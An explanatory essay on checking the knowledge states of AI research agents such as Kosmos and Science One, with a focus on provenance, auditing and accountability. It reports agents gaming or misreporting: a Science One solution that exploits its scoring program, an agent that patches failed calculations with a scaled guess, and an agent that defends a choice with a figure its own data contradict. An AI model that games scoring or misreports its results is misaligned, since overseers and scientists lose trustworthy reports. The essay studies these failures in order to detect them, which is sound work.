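# Human validation and accountability for knowledge states maintained by AI systems

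## What a knowledge state is and what checking it involves

An AI system that does research for hours or weeks has to keep track of what it has found, because each step depends on the ones before. Its knowledge state is everything it currently treats as true or probable and uses for its next step. Scientists now publish findings from these states, and companies plan to base drug programmes on them. So it matters whether a person can check a knowledge state and who is accountable when part of it is wrong.

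Kosmos, which Edison Scientific released in November 2025, is one such system. It consists of many agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions such as running code and searching for papers, as well as answer questions.

### One cycle of Kosmos

A run starts with a scientist, who supplies a research objective and a dataset. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe what follows as a repeated cycle. The system launches up to ten tasks in parallel. Some go to data analysis agents, which write and run code on the dataset, and others go to literature search agents, which find and read papers. When the tasks finish, Kosmos adds summaries of their results to a shared record, the world model. It then queries the world model to propose the tasks for the next cycle. (In other parts of AI research, "world model" often means a model's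 learned picture of its environment. Here it means a structured and updated record of findings that the agents share.)

The cycles run for up to 12 hours, until the system judges the objective complete. Kosmos then writes three or four reports. Every statement in them cites a paper or a Jupyter notebook, which is a file that holds analysis code and its output.

One run on brain ageing shows how the record steers the work. The scientists gave Kosmos gene-activity data from mice aged 6 to 28 months and asked why certain neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region that Alzheimer's disease affects early, are so vulnerable. Kosmos first found that a gene called *Atp10a* was more active in those neurons than in comparable neurons elsewhere in the cortex. It then searched the literature and learned that the gene produces a flippase, an enzyme that helps to keep the two sides of a cell membrane different.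 Further analysis showed that the gene's activity falls with age. Kosmos tested whether other flippases make up for the loss and found that they do not, since nine of them fell as well. So it proposed that the loss exposes an "eat me" signal on the neurons, and the brain's immune cells then remove them. Each task depended on an earlier result, so if the first entry had been wrong, the later ones would probably have been about something else.

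An average Kosmos run includes 166 data analysis agent runs and 36 literature agent runs, which together execute about 42,000 lines of code and read about 1,500 papers. That is far more text than a language model can work on at once. In Edison's launch announcement, *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) give this as the reason the system has a world model. Their earlier system, Robin, could take only a limited number of steps before its context window filled up.

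### The three places where knowledge can sit

The world model is only part of Kosmos's knowledge state. Its language models learned a great deal of biology in training, and each agent also works from the text it has received for its current task. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory in AI systems, similarly distinguishes between memory in the model's weights, in its context window and in an external store.

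The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold the model's general knowledge. No one can read a belief off them directly. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, gives the example of a user's birthday. If a model has learned the date through training, it is unclear where in the weights the date is. Removing one such fact is also difficult, and changing it means more training. According to the survey, this is why most deployed agents keep what they learn in a store outside the model.

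The context window is the text that the model is working on at a given moment: its instructions, the results of its last tool calls, and whatever it has just retrieved. A person can read this text if the scaffold saves a copy. The scaffold is the program that prompts the model, routes its tool calls and keeps its records. But windows now run to millions of tokens (word fragments), so reading one in full is a lot of work. A sentence's presence in the window also does not prove that it had any effect. Liang and colleagues note that models tend to give more weight to the beginning and end of the window and to neglect the middle. To process the text, the model converts it into an internal cache of numbers, which a person cannot read. *Learning to Remember* (2026) groups this cache with the weights as memory inside the model.

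That leaves the memory store: text or data outside the model that an agent writes and later reads back. A person can usually open it and read it directly. It can also carry provenance, the recorded history of a claim, meaning its sources, the steps that produced it, and who or what changed it. (A claim here is one statement that can be true or false by itself.)

AI systems store their knowledge states in quite different forms. OpenScientist, an open-source research system tested on clinical data, saves its findings after each iteration in a "knowledge state data structure", a plain-text JSON file that anyone can open in an editor (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, *OpenScientist*, 2026). *AI-Supervisor* (Long, 2026) instead uses a graph whose nodes stand for papers, methods, benchmarks and known gaps, and whose edges stand for the relations between them. Every node and edge *x* has a flag *U*(*x*),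 which is 0 if the system has verified the item and 1 if it has not. New nodes start at 1, and the system changes them to 0 only after an empirical test.

AI-Supervisor also marks an edge with a 1 when it tries and fails to reproduce a method's published performance, so the flag alone does not show whether a result failed its test or no agent has tested it. A 0 does not mean that a person has looked at the result, because agents run the tests and compare the findings.

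The larger difficulty is that the store is never the whole state. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that an agent's beliefs may be spread across explicit memory, retrieved text, accumulated summaries and model parameters, and that only some of these contain explicit propositions. Suppose the store records a gene as irrelevant to a disease while the weights associate the two strongly. The agent's next hypothesis could draw on either, and a person who has read only the store cannot tell which to expect.

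### Four questions about one claim

Rodriques and Hinks describe Kosmos reports as "fully auditable" because a reader can trace each conclusion to particular lines of code or passages in the literature. This is an advantage over a system that gives no sources, but tracing a claim does not validate it, because validation means checking whether the claim is true or well supported. Mitchener and colleagues themselves write that no automated method can reliably tell whether a traceable claim is accurate, novel or significant, and the scientists who checked a sample of statements from Kosmos reports judged about a fifth of them wrong.

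It helps to ask whether any claim in a knowledge state is true, whether the recorded evidence supports it, whether the system actually relies on it, and who is accountable for it. People often treat a good answer to one of these questions as a good answer to all four.

An invented case shows how the answers can differ. A research system studying ageing in mice has stored the entry "Protein P is lower in old mice than in young mice (notebook 14)". The claim is true, since other laboratories have established that P falls with age, but notebook 14 does not support it. The code read missing measurements as zeros, and the old mice had more of them. Without those zeros, the difference disappears. When someone deletes the entry and restarts the system several times from the same point, it proposes the same experiments on P as before each time. The entry was making no difference to these proposals,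 because the model had learned from its training data that P and ageing are linked. The record lists a notebook and an agent run, but no person who can answer for the claim.

This entry would pass a comparison with the literature but fail a check against the notebook. Correcting the entry would not change what the system did next. Roberts and colleagues found OpenScientist making the same mistake with empty cells in an Alzheimer's study, where it counted participants who had no brain scan as having a negative scan.

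The opposite case, a false claim with proper evidence behind it, is just as easy to construct. Suppose that each of the 166 analysis runs in a Kosmos session tested one hypothesis at the usual 5% significance threshold, and that none of the hypothesized effects was real. About eight tests (166 × 0.05) would still come out significant. Each would have working code and a correctly computed p-value, and a reader who opened any one of those notebooks would find nothing wrong with it. Only someone who knew how many other tests were run could see the problem. Roberts and colleagues list among OpenScientist's faults that it doesn't correct for the number of tests across iterations.

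It is much harder to establish truth in some fields than in others. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics and program search, where a computer can check a candidate solution at almost no cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A biological claim may therefore remain in a knowledge state for weeks, with other work already depending on it, before an experiment provides much evidence for or against it.

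Whether a conclusion relied on the evidence it cites is easily overlooked, because a citation looks like a reason. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains and analysed the traces, the step-by-step records of what the agents did. In 68% of traces, an agent gathered a result and then carried on without incorporating it. That is the share of traces in which this happened at all, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. The study used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are well behind current models, so newer models may do better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the labelling. The study still gives good grounds for not assuming that a result in the record influenced the conclusion that follows it.

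Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a claim, correct it and bear the consequences if it is wrong. For a claim in a Kosmos report, the candidates include the scientist who set the objective, the group that supplied the data, Edison, and whoever publishes or acts on the report. This now matters commercially, because in June 2026 Edison Scientific (2026) announced a partnership with Population Health Partners to start biotechnology companies using Kosmos. A complete provenance record would help decide who should answer for a bad claim, but it cannot create the duty to answer for it.

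### DENDRAL, where the record was the reasoning

Evidence and reliance were not always so easy to separate. DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Carl Djerassi developed from 1965, was one of the first AI programs to produce a scientific result. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, call it the first expert system (a program that applies specialist knowledge in the form of explicit rules) for forming scientific hypotheses. *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) describes its task as finding the most plausible structure of an organic molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of the fragments into which the molecule breaks. DENDRAL generated candidate structures, compared them with the spectrum and eliminated those that did not fit.

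Ríos-García and colleagues stress that a chemist could inspect every one of these inference steps. The written rules were the same rules that DENDRAL executed, so if the record showed that it had rejected a structure because of a missing fragment, that was the actual reason. A language model's written explanation is not guaranteed to give the actual reason, because the explanation is another output of the process it describes.

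DENDRAL's conclusions could still be wrong, since a rule could contain bad chemistry. But a person who suspected an error could find the rule and fix it, which would change how the program behaved. This approach limited DENDRAL to one type of problem, while Kosmos has worked on datasets from metabolomics, materials science, neuroscience and genetics without new rules for each. Some current work tries to recover part of DENDRAL's transparency. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (2026), for instance, describes language-model agents that run biology experiments in an automated laboratory under explicit logical constraints and fixed vocabularies. People can inspect those constraints much as they could inspect DENDRAL's rules, though the underlying language model remains as opaque as any other.

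### Why a changing state is harder to check than a paper

A knowledge state changes with every cycle, so anyone who wants to check it must first say which version they mean. A finished paper has a fixed text, a date and named authors, so two reviewers who disagree about it are still reviewing the same document.

In a run on Alzheimer's disease, Kosmos went through 35 iterations and produced reports after iterations 8 and 35. Mitchener and colleagues found the earlier report more cohesive, so they used it to write new titles and summaries by hand. They then generated a final report from those summaries and the agent runs from all 35 iterations. This was not improper, and their methods section discloses it, but there are now three versions of what Kosmos found, and people partly wrote the last one. An audit, meaning a systematic examination of a knowledge state and its records by someone other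 than its producer, would need all three versions and a record of who changed what.

Reports also leave out most of the work that shaped them. An average Kosmos report contains three or four discovery narratives, each with about 25 claims based on eight or nine agent runs. The narratives therefore draw on at most 36 of the roughly 200 agent runs. The results of the other runs also go into the world model, where they can affect which tasks come next.

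Checkers can rerun a single Kosmos notebook to see whether they get the same answer, as they sometimes can with the code for an ordinary computational paper, but they cannot check the whole state this way. Mitchener and colleagues warn that separate runs may not converge on the same discoveries and that the direction of research is sensitive to how the scientist words the objective. For this reason, Rodriques and Hinks often run Kosmos several times on one objective to sample the different routes it can take. A new run will not recover the state at iteration 8 if nobody saved it.

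A reviewer normally reads a paper before others build on it, but an agent builds on its own entries within minutes. Foster observes that a continuously operating agent acts between human observations, so by the time someone notices a problem, the decisions behind it may have been made long before, with no one watching. Zitnik expects AI systems to reason over days to months and to keep reviewing their hypotheses as results come in, which would give such decisions much longer to accumulate.

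One response is to stop the system at chosen points. The version of Kosmos that Mitchener and colleagues describe did not allow this, since scientists could not interact with it during a run. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that also keeps a persistent world state but works in cycles of minutes and has a semi-autonomous mode with selected human checkpoints. Roberts and colleagues added a mode to OpenScientist that lets a scientist give feedback during the analysis. A pause gives the person a fixed version of the knowledge state to read. How much of it they can examine before the system has to resume depends on its size, and a run like those of Kosmos can add ten new summaries in a single cycle.

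## How errors enter a knowledge state and stay there

In *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, Mukherjee (2026) describes an AI chemistry agent that asked whether a particular molecule had a known hepatobiliary side effect, meaning harm to the liver, gallbladder or bile ducts. This is a routine question in drug research, but the agent made a small error and based its next steps on the wrong answer. An error like this can affect which tools an agent calls, which evidence it uses and what it decides.

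Most claims in a knowledge state go through the same stages. An agent observes something, summarises it and stores the summary. Later, the same agent or another one retrieves the summary and builds on it. Errors can enter at any of these stages, and they usually become harder to recognise at later ones.

### Wrong from the first observation

Chemistry programs usually exchange molecules as text strings, and a string with one wrong character can still validly describe a different molecule. A tool that receives that string will return a correct answer about the wrong molecule. *DrugCoding* (2026), which presents a programming agent for drug discovery, counted the actions in which a molecule string or pair of molecules did not match what the task required. The new agent had 111 such actions, and three comparison agents had between 398 and 494 each.

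Errors can also come from the tools an agent uses. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for cases in which a scientific database appears to answer normally but leaves something out, without warning the agent or the user. For example, a database might return the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then reports as "the records". The study confirmed 91 such failures in 198 test cases across 15 biological resources. Most came from the databases' programming interfaces or from the wrappers, the small programs agents use to call them, and relatively few came from the agent misreading a good answer. Because the test cases targeted suspected faults, these figures don't show how often ordinary queries fail. The agent usually reported obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't flag results that were probably incomplete.

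An agent can have the right data and still analyse it badly. *TxBench-PP* (2026) tested agents on preclinical drug research, and its developers read 1,834 failed runs by hand. In 71% of the runs where they could identify a scientific error, the error was in method or calibration, such as a skipped quality check or an overly strict cutoff. Most of the failed runs contained a plausible analysis, so a reader skimming one would probably not notice anything wrong.

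### Evidence that changes nothing

An agent also has to use what it observes. The most detailed study of whether agents do this is the 25,000-run study by Ríos-García and colleagues (April 2026). Four of its eight domains mainly require the agent to carry out a known procedure: molecular simulation, building models of surfaces with molecules attached, predicting material properties with machine learning, and operating an atomic force microscope. Three require it to form and test hypotheses: determining a molecule's structure from spectra, identifying ions in a solution, and inferring the layout of a hidden circuit. The eighth, planning the synthesis of a molecule, falls in between.

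The researchers took a balanced sample of the traces and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn each one into a graph. The model labelled steps as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update of a belief or a commitment to an answer. It drew arrows between related steps, for example where evidence contradicted a hypothesis, and had to give a quote from the trace for each label and arrow. An agent that tests a hypothesis, gets a contrary result and revises its belief produces a loop in the graph. An agent that calls tools without referring back to earlier results produces a straight line.

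| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| The agent gathers evidence and proceeds without using it | 68% |
| The agent states a hypothesis and never tests it | 53% |
| The agent revises a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

Some of these numbers may be less bad than they look, because an agent that follows a known procedure successfully may have no belief to update. Unused evidence was most common in the procedural domains, at 82% of traces, and the agents performed best there, so some of it must have been harmless. The 60% figure for the hypothesis-driven domains is more worrying, because the agents often failed in them. In the spectroscopy and ion tasks, the probability of succeeding in all of four to six attempts was below 5%.

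The labelling seems reasonably reliable. On 25 traces, the model agreed with human annotators 95.7% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. However, an expert had first revised the prompts until the labels matched the expert's own reading, so high agreement is less surprising. The graphs also show only the reasoning the agents wrote down.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix the problem, since the choice of scaffold explained only 1.5% of the variance in success that their statistical model captured, compared with 41.4% for the AI model's reasoning ability. I think this conclusion is too strong for a study that tested two general-purpose scaffolds, neither of which made the agent record its beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found that agents with only a planning step never wrote down a belief and updated it.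 They did so when a protocol required it, and some of their beliefs flipped in each direction.

No one seems to have published a rerun of the April study on models newer than its original three, but two later studies found similar behaviour. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave Claude agents 22 data analysis tasks and then altered the data. When the data no longer supported the expected answer, the agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit, often after noticing that the evidence was gone. When the data supported the opposite answer, 61% of runs switched to that answer and 30% kept the original one. Harmless changes, such as renaming identifiers, made almost no difference, so chance does not explain the results.

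*Crucible* (2026) includes examples from recent Chinese models working on chemistry problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned eight calculations of a molecule's energy, and the tool rejected four of them. The agent noted that the remaining results were not enough, filled the gap with a correction scaled from another shape of the molecule, and submitted twice the reference value. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next ranked a compound first after a tool had reported a problem with its molecular formula. If only the final answers go into a memory store, these warnings are lost.

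### What summaries lose and what they add

Agents summarise because they can't keep everything in context. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, points out that a summary can drop the exact identifier or date that a later step needs and still do well on tests of overall recall. Losing a source is especially damaging, because without it nobody can tell whether two entries rest on the same observation.

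Suppose notebook 14 shows Protein P falling with age in mice, and an agent stores "P declines with age (notebook 14)". A second agent reads this and writes, in a summary about cell repair, that its results fit "the known decline of P". A third agent reads both entries and reports that several lines of evidence point to P. Only one notebook supports the decline, and the claim may remain even if that notebook is withdrawn, because two of the three entries don't mention it.

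Counting the same result more than once can have a large effect on an agent's confidence. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 20%, and a result comes in that is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The odds go from 1:4 to 1:1, so the probability should rise to 50%. An agent that counts the result three times multiplies the odds by 64 instead of 4 and arrives at 94%.

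Summaries can also add claims that their sources don't support. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 memories that AI systems had written from long conversations, and checked whether the earlier conversation supported the full meaning of each one. For instance, a memory that someone moved to Boston because of a new job needs evidence of the move, the job and the causal link between them. An AI system that has seen evidence of the move and the job can easily add the causal link itself.

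Many memories looked unsupported when the researchers checked them against only the passages that the writer had cited. Nearly 60% of these turned out to be supported when the researchers included up to 12 more passages from the earlier conversation, so incomplete citations were also a common problem. But 17% to 21% of the memories remained unsupported.

Liu and Zhao tested an obvious remedy, which is to check each memory before storing it. The three open-weight models they used as checkers accepted between 59% and 89% of the unsupported memories, depending on the set-up. Qwen3-30B-A3B accepted 66 of 78 when given only the citations. With the wider history and instructions to check each part of a memory separately, it still accepted 60, a difference that could be due to chance. It also rejected about 9% of the 313 supported memories. The check would therefore have reduced the share of unsupported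 memories in the store only from 20% to about 17%.

These checkers are fairly small models, and a stronger one may do better. The memories came from conversations, whereas a research system mostly summarises code output and papers. Models also produced the reference labels, with a separate adjudication where they disagreed. Still, a research summary often consists of the kind of causal statement that was difficult for these checkers.

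### An agent's own notes as evidence

Once an entry is in the store, the agent may retrieve it and treat it as knowledge. Ding and colleagues note that an old summary can override fresh evidence simply because the retrieval system ranks it higher. The agent then writes a new conclusion based on the old one, and the store contains two entries that agree.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, measured the effects of this loop. In their experiment, a model retrieves a random sample of records from a store, answers a question and adds its answer to the store. It does this 150 times and never deletes anything. The researchers chose the initial share of false records, and used mostly invented facts so that they could trace each error.

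The expected share of false records rises whenever the probability that the next record is false exceeds the current share. If five of ten records are false and the next one has a 70% chance of being false, the expected share rises from 50% to about 52%. The next sample is then slightly more likely to contain false records, and the models copied errors more readily the more of them they retrieved. As a result, the stores tended to end up either nearly clean or almost entirely false. Of 220 runs that began with 90% false records, only 3.6% finished in a middle range, compared with the roughly 21% expected if outcomes had been evenly spread.

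Stronger models also ended up with mostly false stores. In a test of frontier models, this happened in 85% of the runs, including all 20 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chen and colleagues had predicted less than 50%. In a version with 36 real facts, knowing a fact better made models less likely to copy an error about it but did not prevent copying. When every retrieved record was false, models copied the error 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best.

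They also tried several remedies. Adding verified records worked better early in a run than late, because the first few steps largely determined whether the store would become mostly true or mostly false. Labelling records by origin made no difference unless the label was correlated with truth. Admitting only answers that passed a consistency test made things worse. False records reached 99.3% of the store for every model, because false answers are the consistent ones when most of the store is false.

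These rates shouldn't be applied to real systems. The experiment retrieved records at random, but deployed agents usually rank them by similarity to the query. Switching to that kind of ranking changed the share of runs that ended mostly false by 50 percentage points. A research system also keeps receiving new data from outside. The experiment does show that an agent can fill its store with errors without anyone supplying new ones, and that agreement among its entries may not be evidence that they are true.

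### Right results with wrong explanations

Some errors in an explanation survive because the result is correct. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, had agents work with a simulated light detector in ice. The agents had to find out whether photon arrival times could be used to distinguish muons from electrons, which both produce flashes of light as they pass through the ice. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6, and in 3 of 8 with two other frontier models, the agent reached a result that its own data reproduced but defended it with an explanation that was wrong or went beyond what it had tested.

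Three of the Claude runs wrongly concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst than muons. The agents measured the share of photons that arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event's total duration, which at a distance of 10 metres was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. But muons produce the sharper burst, with about 37% of their photons arriving within one nanosecond of the first, compared with 17% for electrons. Electron events contain more photons, so a few late ones lengthen the total duration and most of the light falls into the first quarter of it. At 25 metres the difference in first-quarter shares disappeared, with 51% for both particles.

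If a knowledge state stored "electrons produce a sharper initial burst", anyone who reran the analysis at 10 metres would get the same numbers and might approve the entry. An agent that used the entry to design a detector at another distance would start from the wrong physics.

An agent that corrects one error can still make another a few steps later. In a different run, Eulig planted a false claim in the instructions. The agent tested the claim and correctly rejected it, but then defended its choice of measurement by claiming a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table showed 6.7.

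Eulig proposes repeating the test under neighbouring conditions, such as another distance. This catches claims that are too general. The remaining cases had to be compared with the correct measurement, which is available in a test but not in a real discovery. The sample is also small, with 28 runs in one simulation.

### The arithmetic of a long chain

If a conclusion depends on ten steps, and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For twenty steps, it is about 12%. To get all ten right 90% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99% of the time.

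If 0.9 is the probability that a step is right given that all the earlier steps were right, then 35% is correct whether or not errors are independent. If 0.9 is the average accuracy of steps across many runs, the calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is false whenever one step passes a bad input to the next.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis, in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. In the software and computer-use runs, where every step had a label, a step was about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous one was wrong.

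Suppose an error is 12 times as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one, and steps are still right 90% of the time on average. An error then follows a correct step about 4.8% of the time and a wrong step about 57% of the time. The probability that all ten steps are right is 0.9 × 0.952⁹, or about 58%, compared with 35% if errors are independent. But the chains that fail contain 2.4 wrong steps on average instead of 1.5.

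In the extreme case, all the errors have the same cause. If all ten steps use the same column of data, they may all be right 90% of the time and all be wrong the other 10%, when the column is misread. Ten results that agree are then no better evidence than one. Agents that run on the same model could share errors in a similar way.

In the runs Rahman and colleagues studied, the agent still solved the task after its first mistake 30.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of runs it never detected the error. Software agents often missed their mistakes but recovered anyway, because feedback from the environment exposed the problem. Computer-use agents more often noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck. A system that studies ageing or drug effects gets feedback like a software agent's when its code crashes, but if the code runs and the biology is wrong, the error may go uncorrected until someone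 runs an experiment.

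## Recording what each claim rests on

Some of these errors survive because an entry has lost its link to what it came from, as in the summaries about Protein P. A system can avoid this by storing those links with the claims in a provenance graph.

### A graph for one claim

In a provenance graph, the nodes represent datasets, code runs, papers and claims, and the edges represent the relations between them. Many systems start from PROV, a standard the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. PROV can express that a notebook used a dataset or that a table came from a notebook. However, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in AI agents, points out that PROV has no relation for "supports" or "contradicts".

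Suppose a system adds those two relations and records the claim "Protein P falls with age in mice" like this:

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook 14 | used | Mouse dataset, version 2 |
| Result table | produced by | Notebook 14 |
| Result table | supports | The claim |
| Paper A | supports | The claim |
| Paper B | contradicts | The claim |
| The claim | produced by | Summary agent, run 31 |

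An auditor can trace the claim's data by following the edges back through the result table and notebook 14 to version 2 of the dataset. The auditor can also check whether the two supports are independent by looking for a common ancestor. The graph shows none, but the data in Paper A may come from the same mice, and the graph would show that only if someone had recorded it. The graph does show that Paper B contradicts the claim, but not why the system kept the claim, and no edge leads to a person who approved it. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) proposes recording which model version drafted each part of an argument and which human reviewer approved or changed it.

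Some of these edges deserve more trust than others. The scaffold can log "used" and "produced by" automatically, but "supports" and "contradicts" are judgements that either a person or model makes afterwards or the agent declares about its own work. Wang and colleagues regard the agent's own declarations as the weakest kind of edge.

They also distinguish support from influence, since a false memory can cause an action without supporting anything. Testing whether Paper A influenced the conclusion usually means rerunning the agent without it.

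Some graphs leave out conflicts. *VeriGraph* (2026) describes a data analysis agent that builds its graph as it works, with edges from data to data, from data to claims and from claims to further claims. None of these edge types represents a contradiction, so Paper B would have no obvious place in the graph.

### Four measures of auditability

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose four measures of how well an outsider can check a research agent's report. Provenance coverage is the share of claims that have a complete path back to their sources. If *C* is the set of claims and π(*c*) is the path behind claim *c*, then

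PCov = |{*c* ∈ *C* : π(*c*) is complete}| / |*C*|

Suppose the report on Protein P also states that "loss of P slows cell repair" but records no evidence for it. One of the two claims then has a complete path, so coverage is 1/2.

Provenance soundness is the share of citations that actually support their claims. Let *Q* be the set of all pairs in which a claim *c* cites a source *s*. A checker gives each pair a score ν(*c*, *s*) between 0 and 1 for how strongly the source implies the claim, and a pair counts as valid if its score exceeds a threshold τ:

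PSnd = |{(*c*, *s*) ∈ *Q* : ν(*c*, *s*) > τ}| / |*Q*|

The claim about age cites the result table and Paper A. Suppose the table scores 0.9, but Paper A scores 0.3 because it measured the activity of the gene for P rather than the protein. Only the table meets a threshold of 0.5, so soundness is also 1/2. The repair claim has no citations, so it doesn't lower this score. An agent could improve its soundness by leaving weak claims uncited, but its coverage would fall.

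In this example, the real mistake is behind the valid pair. Notebook 14 treated missing measurements as zeros, but the table it produced does show lower values in old mice, so a check that compares the claim only with the table will pass the claim.

Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the system detects and reports:

CTran = |*D*| / |*K*|

Here *K* is the set of source pairs that contradict each other about the same thing, and *D* is the subset that the system reports. If the system reports that Paper B disagrees with the result table, the score is 1/1; otherwise it is 0/1. In practice *K* is hard to know. A system that never retrieves Paper B has no conflict to report, so it looks transparent unless the auditor searches the literature independently.

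Audit effort is the average time *T*(*c*), in minutes, that an expert needs to verify a claim, given the claim, its path and the cited sources. For a sample of claims *S*,

AEff = (1/|*S*|) × Σ *T*(*c*)

Rasheed and colleagues want verification to take far less effort than producing the report. An average Kosmos report contains roughly 75 to 100 claims. If each took ten minutes to verify, checking them all would take 12 to 17 hours, about as long as the run or longer. They suggest counting the steps and sources in a claim's path as an easy substitute for timing experts. The count could mislead, because a one-step path may lead to a notebook that takes an hour to understand.

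So far these measures are only a proposal. Rasheed and colleagues illustrate them with a constructed comparison of two reports and do not apply them to a working agent.

### Binding claims to files

Most logging tools for agents record prompts, model outputs, tool calls and timestamps. This is useful for debugging, but a scientist who doubts one sentence in a report still has to work out which of hundreds of events it depends on. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose to keep a record of the files and claims as well. If an agent's draft gives an accuracy of 87.4 and the experiment produced 84.7, the process would go like this:

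1. The system gives the experiment log an identifier and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It does the same for the draft.
3. It extracts the sentence containing 87.4 as a separate claim and links it to the draft.
4. It links the claim to the experiment log and to the exact row and value that the sentence relies on.
5. A checker reads that row and finds 84.7.
6. The system attaches the verdict "unsupported" to the claim, with both numbers and the version of the checker.

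An auditor can then ask for all unsupported claims without reading any model calls. The system only adds to this log, so if a later checker disagrees, both verdicts remain. The system also records rejected candidates and failed replications, which would let an auditor count how many hypotheses it tested before it reported a significant result.

Yin and colleagues have not evaluated the design. They suggest giving reviewers AI-written manuscripts with and without such a record and measuring how long the reviewers take to find the unsupported claims.

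*VeriLoop* (2026) uses a similar register to decide whether an agent may deliver its report. Each claim starts as "proposed" and becomes "supported" only after passing seven checks. One confirms that the log file exists and that its hash matches. Another blocks changes to the claim's wording after the latest evidence came in. But four checks rely only on what the agent has declared, such as which baselines it ran, so a false declaration could pass.

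### Science One

Google's Science One, called ScientistOne in its technical paper, also changes the text when a claim fails its check. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages. The system first searches a scholarly database and reads up to 100 papers in full. Agents then develop solutions in parallel, while an evaluation program scores each solution and the system logs the results. Finally, the system writes a paper.

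The writing stage starts with an outline in which every factual claim has a tag that points to a log line, a score, a citation or another stored result. A program confirms that each tagged item exists and that the main score is correct. A language model looks for contradictions and exaggerated claims, and the system revises the outline before turning it into prose.

A Claim Verifier then checks the prose again, because paraphrasing can introduce new errors. It compares numbers with the logs, citations with the abstracts of the cited papers, and descriptions of methods with the experimental record. Another step rewrites sentences that overstate their evidence. According to the technical paper, this step also removes claims it can't support, but Meng and Pfister (2026) write in Google's announcement, *Science One Framework*, that such claims are restated "conservatively rather than removed".

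Meng and colleagues compared Science One with four other research systems on five problems in computer systems, such as reducing the cost of cloud data transfers. All five systems used the same language model, and each produced 15 papers.

| System | Reported scores that held up on a rerun | References that do not exist | Papers whose method matches the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science One | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
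| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |

The differences are large, but Google's researchers adapted the competing systems to these tasks themselves, and AI Scientist-v2 was poorly suited to them. AI Scientist-v2 also had no invented references, because it too takes them from database searches instead of the model's memory.

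Only one Science One paper failed the method check. It describes a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" with a search guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. The Claim Verifier had approved the description. Meng and Pfister's announcement uses almost the same phrase as an example of what the other systems got wrong.

A fourth check looked for solutions that exploit the scoring program. Meng and colleagues report that it missed one such solution in the 15 Science One papers. Only one of the five AI judges flagged the exploit, and the check required a majority, so all 15 papers passed. The researchers confirmed by hand every failure flagged by this check and by the checks of scores and references, but they reviewed only a sample of the judgements on methods. They did not estimate how many failures the checks missed.

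They also tested whether the numbers in Science One's papers match the log lines their tags point to, and 627 of 639 did. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as one triggered by a graphics card's memory size. However, the test accepts differences of up to 5%, so it would have passed the sentence that gave 87.4 instead of 84.7. The main score in each paper had to meet a stricter standard.

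### Papers as decomposed arguments

Each reader and reviewer of an ordinary paper has to work out which evidence and assumptions each conclusion depends on, because the author usually knew this but did not write it down. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, proposes that authors publish each paper with a "blueprint", a graph of its argument. The idea comes from a tool that mathematicians use to divide a long proof into short statements that a computer can then verify.

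The author writes claims, evidence and assumptions as separate nodes and connects them. Each node has a status, and the author is supposed to mark a claim as supported only after the nodes beneath it are ready. A reviewer who sees a problem attaches a "risk" node to the claim, and the author has to answer it or revise the status. Software also warns about structural faults, such as a claim marked "supported" with nothing supporting it.

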